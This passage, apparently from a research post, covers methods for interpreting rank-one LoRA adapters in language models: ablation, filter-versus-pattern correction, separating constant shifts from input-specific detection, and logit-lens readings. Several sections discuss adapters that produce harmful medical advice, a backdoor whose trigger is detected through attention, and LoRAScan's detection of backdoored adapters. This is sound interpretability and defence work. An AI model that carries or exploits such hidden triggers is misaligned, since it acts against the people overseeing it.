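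A clean SAE feature may show that the adapters jointly encode a theme even though each a vector alone remains hard to interpret. Before thresholding, the feature is a weighted sum of adapter activations, u₁(a₁·x₁) + u₂(a₂·x₂) + …, plus a constant. If two adapters receive the same input, as those on the gate and up matrices of a layer do, their terms combine into (u₁a₁ + u₂a₂)·x, which is the activation of a new input vector. Adapters in different layers receive different inputs, so their terms can't be reduced to the activation of a single vector. With only one adapter, there is one number per token, so an SAE has nothing to decompose.

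An SAE of this kind needs the rescaled activations from step 2. It is trained to reduce squared error, so without rescaling, an adapter would have more weight in training just because its a vector is longer.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) finds that public SAEs trained on the original model's activations reconstruct an adapter's contribution poorly, and recommends training an SAE on that contribution instead. For the same reason, Ward and colleagues seem right to train on the adapter activations themselves.

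### Removing adapters and steering with them

We can use a to describe when an adapter acts, but the action may have little effect on the model's predictions. Ward and colleagues tested this by setting adapter outputs to zero (ablation), first one adapter at a time and then one layer at a time. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP adapters had considerably larger effects than attention adapters, and adapters on the gate matrices had the largest average effect.

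This is awkward for anyone who wants readable adapters, because what a gate adapter writes to the residual stream is hard to follow.

They then removed all the adapters of one type and ran the benchmarks again.

| Benchmark | All adapters | Without attention adapters | Without MLP adapters | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| MATH500 | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 83.4% |
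| GPQA-Diamond | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 49.0% |

The MLP adapters clearly accounted for most of the LoRA's effect on the two mathematics benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the last two ablations differ by two questions out of 198, which is too few to rank them.

The table also shows that the attention and MLP adapters depended on each other. If their contributions simply added up, the shares of the gain that survive the two ablations would sum to 100%, as they do on MATH500 (87% and 13%). On GPQA-Diamond they sum to about 45%. On AIME, the model without MLP adapters did worse than the original model, because the attention adapters had learned to work alongside the MLP adapters. A description of one adapter from such a set therefore covers only how it behaves alongside the others.

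Ablation can't fully test an interpretation of the vector a, because setting the adapter's output to zero removes everything the adapter adds, including anything it adds equally at every token. A large effect shows that the adapter matters, but not whether the part that varies with the text is responsible.

Ward and colleagues also tried steering with the adapters' directions, but the results were inconclusive. They report anecdotally that steering had no noticeable effect until the added vector was more than 50 times the normal size of the activation. Beyond that, the model tended to backtrack, often by writing "Wait".

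This result is hard to interpret. The directions may promote reconsidering, with each one weak alone because it is normally one of 448. Or any large enough disturbance may make a reasoning model reconsider, whatever the direction. Adding random vectors of the same size would help to decide, since they should produce just as many "Wait" tokens if the second explanation is right.

The causal evidence is better for the sparser adapters. Hu, Ward and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing these features cut the length of the model's responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model that the adapters imitate also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. So input and output vectors learned in this way can be both describable and causally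 important. But this one habit involved thousands of features, and a single rank-one adapter may not correspond to a single habit.

### A detector's weights and the pattern it detects

The readings so far rely on a·x at actual tokens. Comparing a itself with known directions, such as the stored vector for a word or a steering vector for a concept, is quicker, but it often fails for a reason that isn't specific to language models. For example, a can have a high cosine with the direction for "medicine" without detecting medicine.

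Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained to researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings that a linear model's weights can differ from the pattern the signal produces in the data. For example, one sensor might record the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, while a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best detector has the weights (1, −1). Someone who reads these weights as a picture of the signal would wrongly conclude that the signal lowers the second sensor's reading, when it raises the first sensor's reading and has no effect on the second.

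The weight vector is called a filter, and the vector that describes the signal is called an activation pattern, here (1, 0). A filter has to pick up the signal and suppress everything else (the disturbance), so its weights reflect both jobs. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extends this point to neural networks and states that, in the linear case, the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights.

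Fortunately there is a correction. For an a vector, the pattern is

p = Σₓa / Var(a·x)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together, and Var(a·x) is the variance of the adapter activation. Apart from the scale, each entry of p is the covariance of one input entry with the activation. In other words, p is the average change in the input that accompanies a rise of one unit in a·x.

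In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two equally common classes have average inputs of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the average of the first entry. Within each class, the entries have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The second entry carries no information about the class by itself, but it gets twice the weight because it helps cancel noise in the first. Using both entries instead of only the first raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

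To undo this, one needs the covariance over both classes together. The gap between the averages adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the first variance, which becomes 3.27. Multiplying by the weights gives

- first entry: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67
- second entry: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), as it should be.

Computing p doesn't require building the full covariance matrix, which has about 26 million entries when a has 5,120. While recording activations, one can keep a running average of (a·x − mean of a·x) times (x − mean of x), which is a single vector. Dividing this average by the variance of a·x gives p. As a check, a·p must equal 1.

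#### How large the difference is in language models

The entries of a model's activations are strongly correlated, so a filter and its pattern can differ greatly. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model answers directly would produce the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights (the filter) and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of the two class averages was 0.99.

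The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between those two was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns. By analogy, two adapters whose a vectors are rather different may still detect much the same thing, and comparing their patterns could show this.

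But an adapter may need less correction than a probe. Early in training, a accumulates a weighted sum of inputs, which is closer to a difference of averages than to a finished filter. Training pushes a to cancel irrelevant variation in a·x only once that variation starts to reduce accuracy. I expect a short training run to leave the learned part of a closer to its pattern than a long one does, and the cosine between the two is easy to compute at each checkpoint.

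Multiplying any vector by Σₓ stretches it along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so even the random starting vector a₀ has a pattern that may resemble something familiar. Since covariance is additive, the parts of the pattern due to a₀ and to a − a₀ can be computed separately, and only the second reflects training. The pattern p also depends on the corpus. On the medical training data, it will include whatever accompanies high activations there, such as features of the answers' style that a itself does not detect. Computing p on several corpora shows which parts persist across them.

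#### Steering with the vector that detects

The same distinction affects any attempt to confirm a reading by steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three language models, ranging from a noise-cancelling classifier to the plain difference of averages. They tested how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model, adjusting the steering strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was.

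For an adapter whose a reads the residual stream, adding a raises a·x more than adding any other vector of the same length, at least before normalisation. This activates that one adapter, but the rest of the model reads other directions and may respond very little, because a can consist largely of weights that cancel noise. Adding p produces an input more like those that normally come with a high activation, so it is a fairer test of whether the model treats such inputs as the description suggests.

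This may partly explain why Ward and colleagues needed such large vectors to steer. They say they steered with the LoRA directions but don't specify a or b. A weak response would be unsurprising if they used a, even for an adapter with a correct label, but would need a different explanation if they used b.

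## Telling a detector from a constant shift

Suppose an adapter's activation a·x is 5.2 at the word "dose" and about 4 everywhere else. The label "dose" correctly describes where the activation peaks, but the adapter adds about three-quarters as much of b at every other token. In practice, it acts as a steering vector that is somewhat stronger at "dose". Describing a as a detector requires evidence that the model's behaviour depends on how a·x varies across tokens, not just on its average.

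### How much of the output is constant

Let μ be the average input to the adapted matrix over some set of tokens. Then

a·x = a·μ + a·(x − μ)

The adapter's output is the sum of a shared component, s(a·μ)b, which is the same for every input, and an input-specific component, s(a·(x − μ))b, which averages to zero.

The two can be compared by their average squared length. The average of (a·x)² is (a·μ)² + Var(a·x), because the cross term averages to zero. Both parts carry the same factor, s² times the squared length of b, which cancels and leaves

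constant share = (a·μ)² / [(a·μ)² + Var(a·x)]

Multiplying a by any nonzero number changes the top and bottom equally, so this share is comparable across adapters without any rescaling.

If a·μ is 4 and the standard deviation of a·x is 0.5, the mean accounts for 16/16.25, or 98%, of the average squared activation. If a·μ is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1, it accounts for 0.04/1.04, or 4%. Sorting tokens by activation can give equally tidy lists in both cases, since subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. But in the first adapter, a token four standard deviations below the mean still has an activation of 2, so the adapter adds b there, only less of it than average. In the second, if the activations follow a bell curve, about 42% of tokens have negative activations, and the adapter subtracts b at those tokens.

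An adapter with a high constant share can still be a detector. An adapter whose activation is 0.5 at nearly every token and 20 at one token in 10,000 has a constant share of 87%. Yet its output at the rare token is 40 times as large as elsewhere, and the model's behaviour may depend entirely on that larger output. The share measures how the output is distributed, and only changing the output and observing the model's behaviour can show which part matters.

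### Why a large average is to be expected

The inputs inside a language model are far from centred on zero. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that almost every token's input to the deepest MLP had a positive cosine with the average input, μ. They measured the strength of this average by R, the length of μ divided by the root-mean-square length of the inputs. R generally rose during training, most in the early and middle layers.

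R also gives a baseline for adapters. If a is random, with independent entries of equal variance, then (a·μ)² is on average proportional to the squared length of μ, and Var(a·x) is on average proportional to the total variance of the inputs, with the same constant of proportionality. The constant share pooled over many random vectors is therefore R². If R is 0.9, the pooled share is 81% before any training, although the share for a single vector can be well above or below that.

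Training can raise the share further. Writing each input as μ plus a deviation splits the gradient for a into two sums:

s μ Σ (b·g_t) + s Σ (b·g_t)(x_t − μ)

The first sum is large when adding b lowers the loss at most tokens. This might happen if every training answer shows the same behaviour, as in a dataset containing only bad medical advice. If the dataset also includes ordinary answers, where adding b raises the loss, the first sum partly cancels and differences between inputs have more influence on a. The mix of data therefore probably has a large effect on whether a becomes a detector.

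### Adapters that add one direction

In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses facts scattered through its fine-tuning data to answer questions unlike that data. For example, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities may later be able to name the city. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied several such cases in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. In one, the researchers trained the model to choose the risky option in made-up scenarios, then tested whether it described itself as risk-seeking. In others, a codename stood for a city or a numerical function such as 3x + 2.

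One study used rank-64 adapters, the simplest of which adapted only the down matrix of a single layer. The study compared the vectors this adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. Nearly every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value.

This is a real finding at rank 64, because the adapter could have spread its output over 64 dimensions. But every vector that a rank-one adapter adds is a multiple of b, so the absolute cosine is always 1, even for a perfect detector, and the test can't distinguish a detector from a constant shift. Taking absolute values also hides the sign, so an adapter that adds b at half the tokens and subtracts it at the other half would pass. For a rank-one adapter, only the spread and the sign of a·x are informative.

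Wang and colleagues went on to average the adapter's output into a single vector and add it to the original model. On the function 3x + 2 this reproduced some of the generalisation in early layers, less reliably than the adapter did. Steering vectors that they trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better on every task except one involving a backdoor. (Some of the vectors also point towards readable words, which matters for reading b.)

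These trained vectors were not fully unconditional, because the researchers added them only at the codename's tokens for the city and function tasks, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk tasks. An adapter has to produce any such restriction through a. The experiment is good evidence that one direction is enough, but weaker evidence that an adapter doesn't need to detect anything, particularly on the codename tasks, where a codename detector would have been useful.

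### Keeping or removing the shared component

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested the two components separately on a much larger scale. They trained rank-8 adapters on every linear matrix of 18 language models from seven families, for 26 benchmarks. Seventeen were ordinary tasks with right answers, such as commonsense questions and topic classification. Four were traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate. Three were transformations the model could already perform, such as repeating the input. The last two, a cipher for the first letter of the input and a table that assigned a word to each letter, were arbitrary mappings that the model could learn only from the training data.

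They estimated μ at the last token of held-out prompts. In one run they replaced each adapter's output with its shared component at every token, and in another they subtracted that component at every token. The table shows how much of each adapter's gain over the original model remained.

| Benchmarks | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
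| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

On the tasks, the two figures add up to far more than 100%, so either component alone can produce much of the gain. Two other ways of removing the shared component left 84% and 75% of the gain. The shared component is sufficient for most of what these adapters do on the tasks, but it is hard to argue that it is necessary. The case that it is necessary is stronger for the traits, where removing it eliminated two-thirds of the gain.

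The lookup table lost the most when the input-specific component was missing, which makes sense because the right answer depends on the letter and nothing in the original model supplies it. The input-specific component alone was not enough either. Larger tables depended more on the input-specific component. The shared component alone kept 76% of the gain on a table of 100 entries and 14% on a table of 500. Rank-one and rank-64 adapters both got about 95% of the 500 entries right. So rank-one adapters, at least when there is one on every matrix, can store a lot of information in the variation of a·x if the training data require it.

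Most of the benchmarks didn't require an adapter that responds to the input. Gröger and colleagues also trained one constant vector per layer, with no input vector, and these vectors reached an average accuracy of 74.6% on the 17 tasks, compared with 62.0% for the original models. Rank-one adapters, which can respond to the input, scored 0.1 points lower than the constant vectors, a difference within the margin of error.

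The result depends on which tokens are used to compute μ. Averaging over all prompt positions instead of only the last one reduced the share of the gain that the shared component kept from 85% to 70% on the tasks, and from 87% to 55% on the traits. An adapter can therefore add nearly the same amount to every prompt at one position but quite different amounts at different positions.

The same point limits how far their energy figures apply to token lists. Inside the adapters, the shared component held 89% of the energy on average, and over 99% in the earliest layers. These figures describe variation between prompts at the last prompt token, which in a chat model is usually a fixed piece of formatting, so the inputs there would be rather similar anyway. A description of the input vector a depends instead on how inputs vary from word to word within a passage, and that variation could be much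 larger.

### What an untrained adapter looks like

High alignment figures like these can't establish that fine-tuning learns a constant shift, and a control with random weights shows why.

For each prompt, Gröger and colleagues measured the cosine between the change an adapter made to the residual stream and its average change over all prompts. On the tasks, the cosine averaged 0.91 for trained adapters and 0.84 for untrained adapters with random weights. Most of the alignment therefore comes from the similarity of the inputs and the way the original model processes them, and very little comes from training. The gap was wider on the nine other benchmarks, at 0.84 for trained adapters and 0.66 for untrained ones.

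Training made a much bigger difference to the direction of the shared component. Its cosine with the separately trained constant vectors was 0.64 for trained adapters and 0.06 for random ones. Both kinds of adapter move every prompt in much the same direction, but only the trained adapter's direction is useful. The agreement with the constant vectors, together with the experiments that kept or removed the shared component, is the evidence that this component produces the adapter's effect. Similarly, we can't attribute a constant share of 90% in a rank-one adapter to training unless we know the share for a₀, the random initial value of a.

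None of the 26 benchmarks involves harmful behaviour, but a dataset in which every answer is harmful has the same structure as the traits, with one manner of answering for every question. It is therefore sensible to assume that an adapter trained on such data adds a mostly constant shift, unless there is evidence that its input vector a detects something specific.

### Conditional behaviour from an unconditional vector

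An adapter that makes a model misbehave only when a trigger is present does not necessarily detect the trigger, as a backdoor experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They trained the model to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. A steering vector added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, learned this behaviour with about 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

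They propose that the original model's attention detects the trigger. The steering vector changes the query at the last token. If the change matches the keys of the trigger's tokens, the last token attends to the trigger whenever it is present and picks up information that favours risk. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with equal attention scores, so each gets 1% of the attention. Adding 6 to the score of one trigger token raises its share to e⁶/(e⁶ + 99), or about 80%. In a prompt without the trigger, no token gets this increase, and attention stays about the same.

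To check this, the original model's queries were restored at the last token in all layers, and the backdoor stopped working. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. Both these models and the models with adapters also failed a test of whether they could report having a backdoor, but this doesn't affect the point about conditional behaviour.

An adapter that produces harmful answers only to medical questions could work in the same way. It might add the same amount of b to every question, and the original model might turn that shift into harmful answers only when the question is medical. In that case, a would not be a detector of medicine, even though the harmful behaviour is specific to medicine.

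Some adapters respond selectively to a trigger. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 75 adapters with backdoors across five model families. Their score for each adapted matrix is high when the largest A-side activation in a prompt is both large and far above the prompt's average. They monitored the 5% of matrices where this score varied least on ordinary prompts, and rejected any prompt with an unusually high score. This caught 98.49% of the prompts with triggers. Only a small minority of the matrices gave a clear signal, so a researcher who picked one at random might well miss it. An odd trigger phrase could also score high with an untrained A, which is another reason to keep a₀ for comparison. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found selective activation at rank one too, in adapters they trained on known triggers.

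### Steering vectors against adapters of the same size

A constant vector has fewer parameters than an adapter, so comparisons between them usually vary size as well as whether the shift depends on the input. Meral, Oktay and colleagues removed the difference in size in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026). They studied image and video generators that other developers had improved by reinforcement learning, for example to draw legible text. They froze each original model, added fixed vectors to the outputs of its blocks, and fitted the vectors so that the frozen model imitated the improved one. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token but could differ between early and late steps of generation.

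On six image models, the vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement. The researchers also fitted adapters to imitate the same improved models, using rank two for images and rank one for video to match the vectors' parameter count. Six of the seven comparisons showed no detectable difference between the vectors and the adapters. In the seventh, on a video model, the rank-one adapter did clearly worse, recovering 69.7% compared with the vectors' 111.9%. The vectors could exceed 100% because they were fitted to the improved model's output, not its score. The adapters were on the attention output matrices and the vectors were at the ends of the blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responding to the input, but it gives no sign that doing so helped.

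The result was different when fine-tuning taught the model something new. For six invented people whom the original model couldn't draw, steering vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial likeness, while adapters of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. This agrees with the lookup table. An adapter seems to use its input more when the training data contain information the original model lacks than when they only call for a different manner or standard.

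The image models also more strongly support the idea that attention can turn a constant shift into different effects on different prompts. In one model, Meral and colleagues kept the steering vectors but restored the original keys and values that image tokens read from the prompt's text. Only 20.5% of the gain in legible text and 10.5% of the gain in a measure of human preference remained.

### Tests for a single adapter

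The first step is to centre the activations by running the adapted model on held-out text, recording a·x, and computing its mean and standard deviation separately for prompt tokens, the last prompt token and answer tokens. The first few tokens are best left out, because Wang and colleagues saw the added vectors spike there. Prompt tokens deserve particular attention because, on six tasks that required written answers, Gröger and colleagues found that adapters kept 83% of their gain when active only on the prompt, and 12% when active only on the answer. The lists of top and bottom tokens should show each token's distance from the mean as well as its raw activation.

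Next comes replacing a·x by its mean m, so that the adapter adds smb at every token. If S is the score for the behaviour, the part of the effect that survives is

(S with the constant − S of the original model) / (S of the adapted model − S of the original model)

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 0% of the time, the adapted model 40%, and the model with the constant 36%. Then the constant reproduces 90% of the effect, and describing the adapter's top tokens explains little of the behaviour.

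If little survives, other multiples of b are worth trying before concluding that the variation matters. The trained constants of Gröger and colleagues kept at least 90% of their effect only between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained size, so a mean that is off by half could fail even if another multiple would work. In a more extreme case from Meral and colleagues, the average change in activations recovered 21.5% of the improvement for legible text, while fitted vectors recovered 94.4%, mostly through directions that the average missed. But this adapter writes only multiples of b, so a fitted vector in a new direction would show what the original model can do with a constant, not how the adapter works.

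Theory cannot replace this test. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an equivalence between changing weights and shifting activations, but only to first order. The paper warns that the equivalence may break down for large changes, which may well include a single adapter with a scale of 256.

The reverse test removes the mean, so that the adapter adds s(a·x − m)b. If the behaviour disappears in this test, the result is harder to interpret. A detector might have an activation of 10 at a tenth of all tokens and 0 at the rest. Its mean is 1, so after the subtraction the adapter adds b with a coefficient of −s at the other nine-tenths, where it used to add nothing. If b promotes harmful answers, this suppresses them. Subtracting a separate mean for each kind of position reduces the problem. When Gröger and colleagues removed separate means for the last prompt token and the positions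 before it, 84% of the gain on the tasks survived, compared with 61% for a single mean. Another of their methods, deleting everything along the direction of the shared component, doesn't help at rank one because it deletes the adapter's whole output.

If the behaviour survives both replacement and removal, each component can produce it without the other. If it survives neither, the behaviour may need both components, or the subtraction itself may have caused damage. Shuffling helps to separate these cases. It gives each token the activation of another token in the same kind of position, which preserves the mean and spread of the activations but breaks their link to the text. If the behaviour persists, it didn't need that link.

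For behaviour that depends on a trigger or a topic, exchanging activations is more direct. One can record a·x on prompts with the trigger and use those values when running the adapter on prompts without it, and vice versa. If the behaviour appears whenever the values come from prompts with the trigger, a detects the trigger, whereas if it appears only when the prompt itself contains the trigger, the original model detects it, as in the backdoor experiment.

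The last comparison keeps b and replaces a with a random vector, whose sign and length are chosen to keep the mean activation at m. Random vectors nearly perpendicular to μ have to be discarded, since they would need to be extremely long to match the mean. If the behaviour persists with several random vectors, the trained a contributes little beyond the mean activation it produces. If the behaviour persists only with the trained a, the direction of a matters, and its top tokens are worth describing.

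## Reading what the B vector writes

Everything the adapter adds is a multiple of b, whether a detects something specific or only supplies a constant. Reading b should therefore show what the adapter pushes the model towards. For most matrices, though, b is not a direction in the residual stream, so we first need to convert it into one.

### From b to a residual write direction

The residual write direction is the direction the adapter adds to the residual stream after any later matrix in the same block has acted on b.

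| Adapted matrix | What reaches the residual stream | Is the direction fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Down, attention output | s(a·x) b | Yes |
| Up | s(a·x) W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b) | No, it varies with the gate |
| Value | s Σ_h m_h W_h b_h | Within each head, but the mix of heads varies |
| Gate | roughly s(a·x) W_down(σ′(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ⊙ b) | No |
| Query, key | A change in what attention collects from other tokens | No |

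In the value row, b_h is the part of b that belongs to attention head h, W_h is that head's slice of the output matrix, and m_h is the average of a·x over tokens, weighted by the head's attention. In the gate row, σ′ is the slope of σ.

Models that normalise a block's output are exceptions to the first row. Wang and colleagues note that Gemma 3 does this after the MLP. In such a model, one has to multiply each entry of b by the corresponding gain of that normalisation. The result is still approximate, because adding b also changes how much the normalisation rescales the rest of the block's output.

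For an adapter on an up matrix, the usual shortcut for estimating the direction it writes is W_down b, which leaves out the gate. Suppose b is (1, 1) on two neurons whose columns in the down matrix, c₁ and c₂, are perpendicular and of length one. If the gate is open only for the first neuron at one token and only for the second at another, the adapter writes along c₁ and then along c₂. The shortcut gives c₁ + c₂, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A better estimate takes little computation. Averaging (a·x)σ(W_gate x) over the tokens of interest gives a vector w, and W_down(w ⊙ b) is exactly the average direction the adapter writes at those tokens.

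A gate adapter's b is harder to interpret because W_up x can be positive or negative, so the same b can raise a neuron's activation at one token and lower it at another.

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that rank-one updates to value or output matrices shift the residual stream along one fixed direction, whatever the data, while query and key updates shift it in directions that depend on the context. The proof is for linear attention, a simplified form of attention. For value matrices, the result also holds for ordinary attention with one head, but with several heads the weights m_h differ from token to token, so the direction of the weighted sum can change. In the experiments, query and key updates needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all the attention matrices were trainable,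 the effects of the value and output updates and those of the query and key updates did not simply add up, so reading only the value and output adapters would have missed part of the change.

When there is no fixed direction, you can still measure an average direction. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) takes the derivative of the residual stream with respect to the adapter's strength, at strength zero, and averages it over a dataset. This average is the constant vector that approximates the derivatives with the smallest squared error. The paper's bound on the remaining error grows with the square of the strength, so large scales are a problem here too. If the adapter's activation takes both signs, averaging over all tokens can also cancel out most of the direction. Averaging separately over the tokens at each end of the activation range is safer.

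### Projecting the direction onto the vocabulary

At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the residual stream into one score per token of the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a direction v from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U(γ ⊙ v)

Here γ holds the gains of the model's final normalisation. *U-Space* (2026) points out that omitting such gains changes the direction, not just its length, so it can change which words rank highest. The vector v promotes the words with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Both ends of the ranking matter because an adapter with a negative activation writes −v, which promotes the lowest-scoring words instead.

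Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vectors they had averaged from their rank-64 adapters. For the direction at layer 22 of an adapter trained to choose safe options, eight of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words for caution or reduction, such as "cautious", "lowering" and equivalents of "reduce" in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. The other two were "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if".

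The scores were low, at 0.07 to 0.08. If they are cosines, as the paper's introduction suggests, chance could produce scores this high. Gemma 3 12B has about 262,000 tokens and a residual stream of 3,840 dimensions, and the best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07. The reading is still convincing because eight of the ten tokens share a theme across four languages. Wang and colleagues also checked risk and safety directions from layers 20 to 29 by hand, and found that the share of related words fell at roughly the layers where the adapters worked less well.

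They could not read the directions for the codename tasks, but those directions may still be meaningful. The adapters worked best at layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 2 for the function 3x + 2, and the logit lens is least reliable in early layers. It treats all later layers as if they did nothing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that this works near the output but often fails earlier, where the model has not yet turned its representations into output coordinates.

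Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026 to correct for the effect of later layers. It estimates how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final residual stream, at the same token and later ones, and averages this over many prompts into a matrix J. The token scores then come from Jv instead of v. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes averaging over one thousand prompts, after which each reading takes one matrix product. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens to list both the highest- and the lowest-scoring tokens for a direction, which suits a rank-one adapter because it can add its B vector with either sign.

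The J-lens still reads only single tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, and there may be no single word for a manner of answering, such as giving dangerous advice confidently. It is most informative in the middle of a model, at roughly 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither lens shows much about a direction that works by redirecting attention to a trigger, because its effect depends on what the prompt contains.

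Comparing v with an expected direction, instead of with words, can also fail. For the function task, Wang and colleagues computed an obvious candidate by subtracting the activations on the codename from those on the function's real name. Adding this vector to the model worked well in early layers. But the steering vectors they trained had very low cosines with it, and fairly low cosines with one another when only the random seed differed. Quite different directions can have the same effect, so a low cosine between b and one known direction is weak evidence that b does something else.

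### How a search produces false hits

A word at the top of a list is weaker evidence the more lists someone searched to find it. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *From LoRA to Language*, with adapters for ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household tasks by typing commands. They trained three rank-16 adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first imitated expert play. The second also learned to type "inventory" just before the winning move, and the third to type "look" after first picking something up. The last two followed their rules in 87% and 85% of test games, and the original model never did.

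The researchers then applied the logit lens to the main output directions of each adapter's attention-output and down matrices. The rule words ranked first, but they also ranked first for the adapter without a rule. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first for some combination of layer, direction and sign, so a top rank for "inventory" was not evidence of the hidden rule.

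Medical tokens can easily appear in these lists by chance. Suppose a 28-layer model like this one has a rank-one adapter on the down-projection and attention-output matrices of each layer. That makes 56 b vectors and, with both signs, 112 token lists. Someone who reads the top ten tokens of each list reads 1,120 entries. If 200 of the vocabulary's 152,000 tokens would count as "medical", including capitalised forms and translations, random vectors would give about 1.5 medical hits on average, and at least one hit 77% of the time.

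The problem is worse for real adapters than for random ones, because any adapter trained on the game is likely to promote the game's commands. At rank 16, reading all the directions gives 1,792 lists. If a command came first in only one list out of 20, about 90 lists would have a command at the top, and nearly all of the dozen or so commands would come first in at least one. At rank one, the same proportion gives five or six such lists, so a third or more of the commands could still come first somewhere. Likewise, an adapter trained on bad medical advice will probably promote medical words somewhere, whether or not it causes the bad advice.

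The control is to run the same search, with the same layers, signs and word list, on adapters that share everything except the behaviour. A word's rank is informative only relative to its rank in those adapters. Other words from the same domain can serve as a second control. If "inventory" signals a rule, it should rank higher relative to "open" and "take" in the adapter with that rule than in the others. Fixing the sign in advance from the adapter's activations on real text also helps, because it halves the number of lists.

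One can also subtract what the matched adapters have in common before reading. Swadha and colleagues did this with adapters that another network had generated from skill documents, which are written instructions for a class of tasks. The weight changes for two different skills had an average cosine of 0.88. Without subtracting the average, 40% of an adapter's top 40 words appeared in its own document and 8% in other documents. After the subtraction, the figures were 73% and 11%. But these adapters were built to store the documents' text, so their words were probably easier to find than those of an adapter trained only on behaviour.

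For the game adapters, subtracting the average of the three didn't make the weight reading specific. With so few adapters, words from the other adapters can also appear at the negative end, because subtracting the average from the first adapter leaves two-thirds of the first minus a third of each of the others. A reader who searches both signs may attribute those words to the wrong adapter.

Reading activations worked better. The researchers took the difference in the residual stream between the adapted and original models at 200 points in the game, subtracted the average difference over the three adapters, and applied the logit lens. At layer 26, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the "inventory" rule and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. At layer 24, "look" ranked first for the adapter with the "look" rule and 222nd and 4,400th for the other two.

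Those gaps are large and appeared for two separate rules, but Swadha and colleagues chose the layers after seeing the results, so each comparison used the layer that best suited one adapter. A fairer comparison would choose the layer on half of the game states and test it on the other half, or use each adapter's own best layer. The chosen layers are also close to the output, where the difference may mostly reflect that the adapted model is about to output the word. If so, the gaps confirm the behaviour but don't show which adapter's b produced it.

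With only the adapter's MLP updates in place, the "inventory" model won while following its rule in 92% of 60 development games, compared with 7% with only the attention updates. Searching the attention-output directions for this rule would therefore mostly have added chances for false hits. Keeping only the updates in layers 9 to 18 gave 52%, and keeping only those in layers 19 to 27 gave 48%, so neither range accounted for the whole rule.

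### Comparing the direction with an SAE's dictionary

An SAE's dictionary contains labelled directions that need not correspond to single words. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why feeding v into the encoder to see which features respond gives misleading results.

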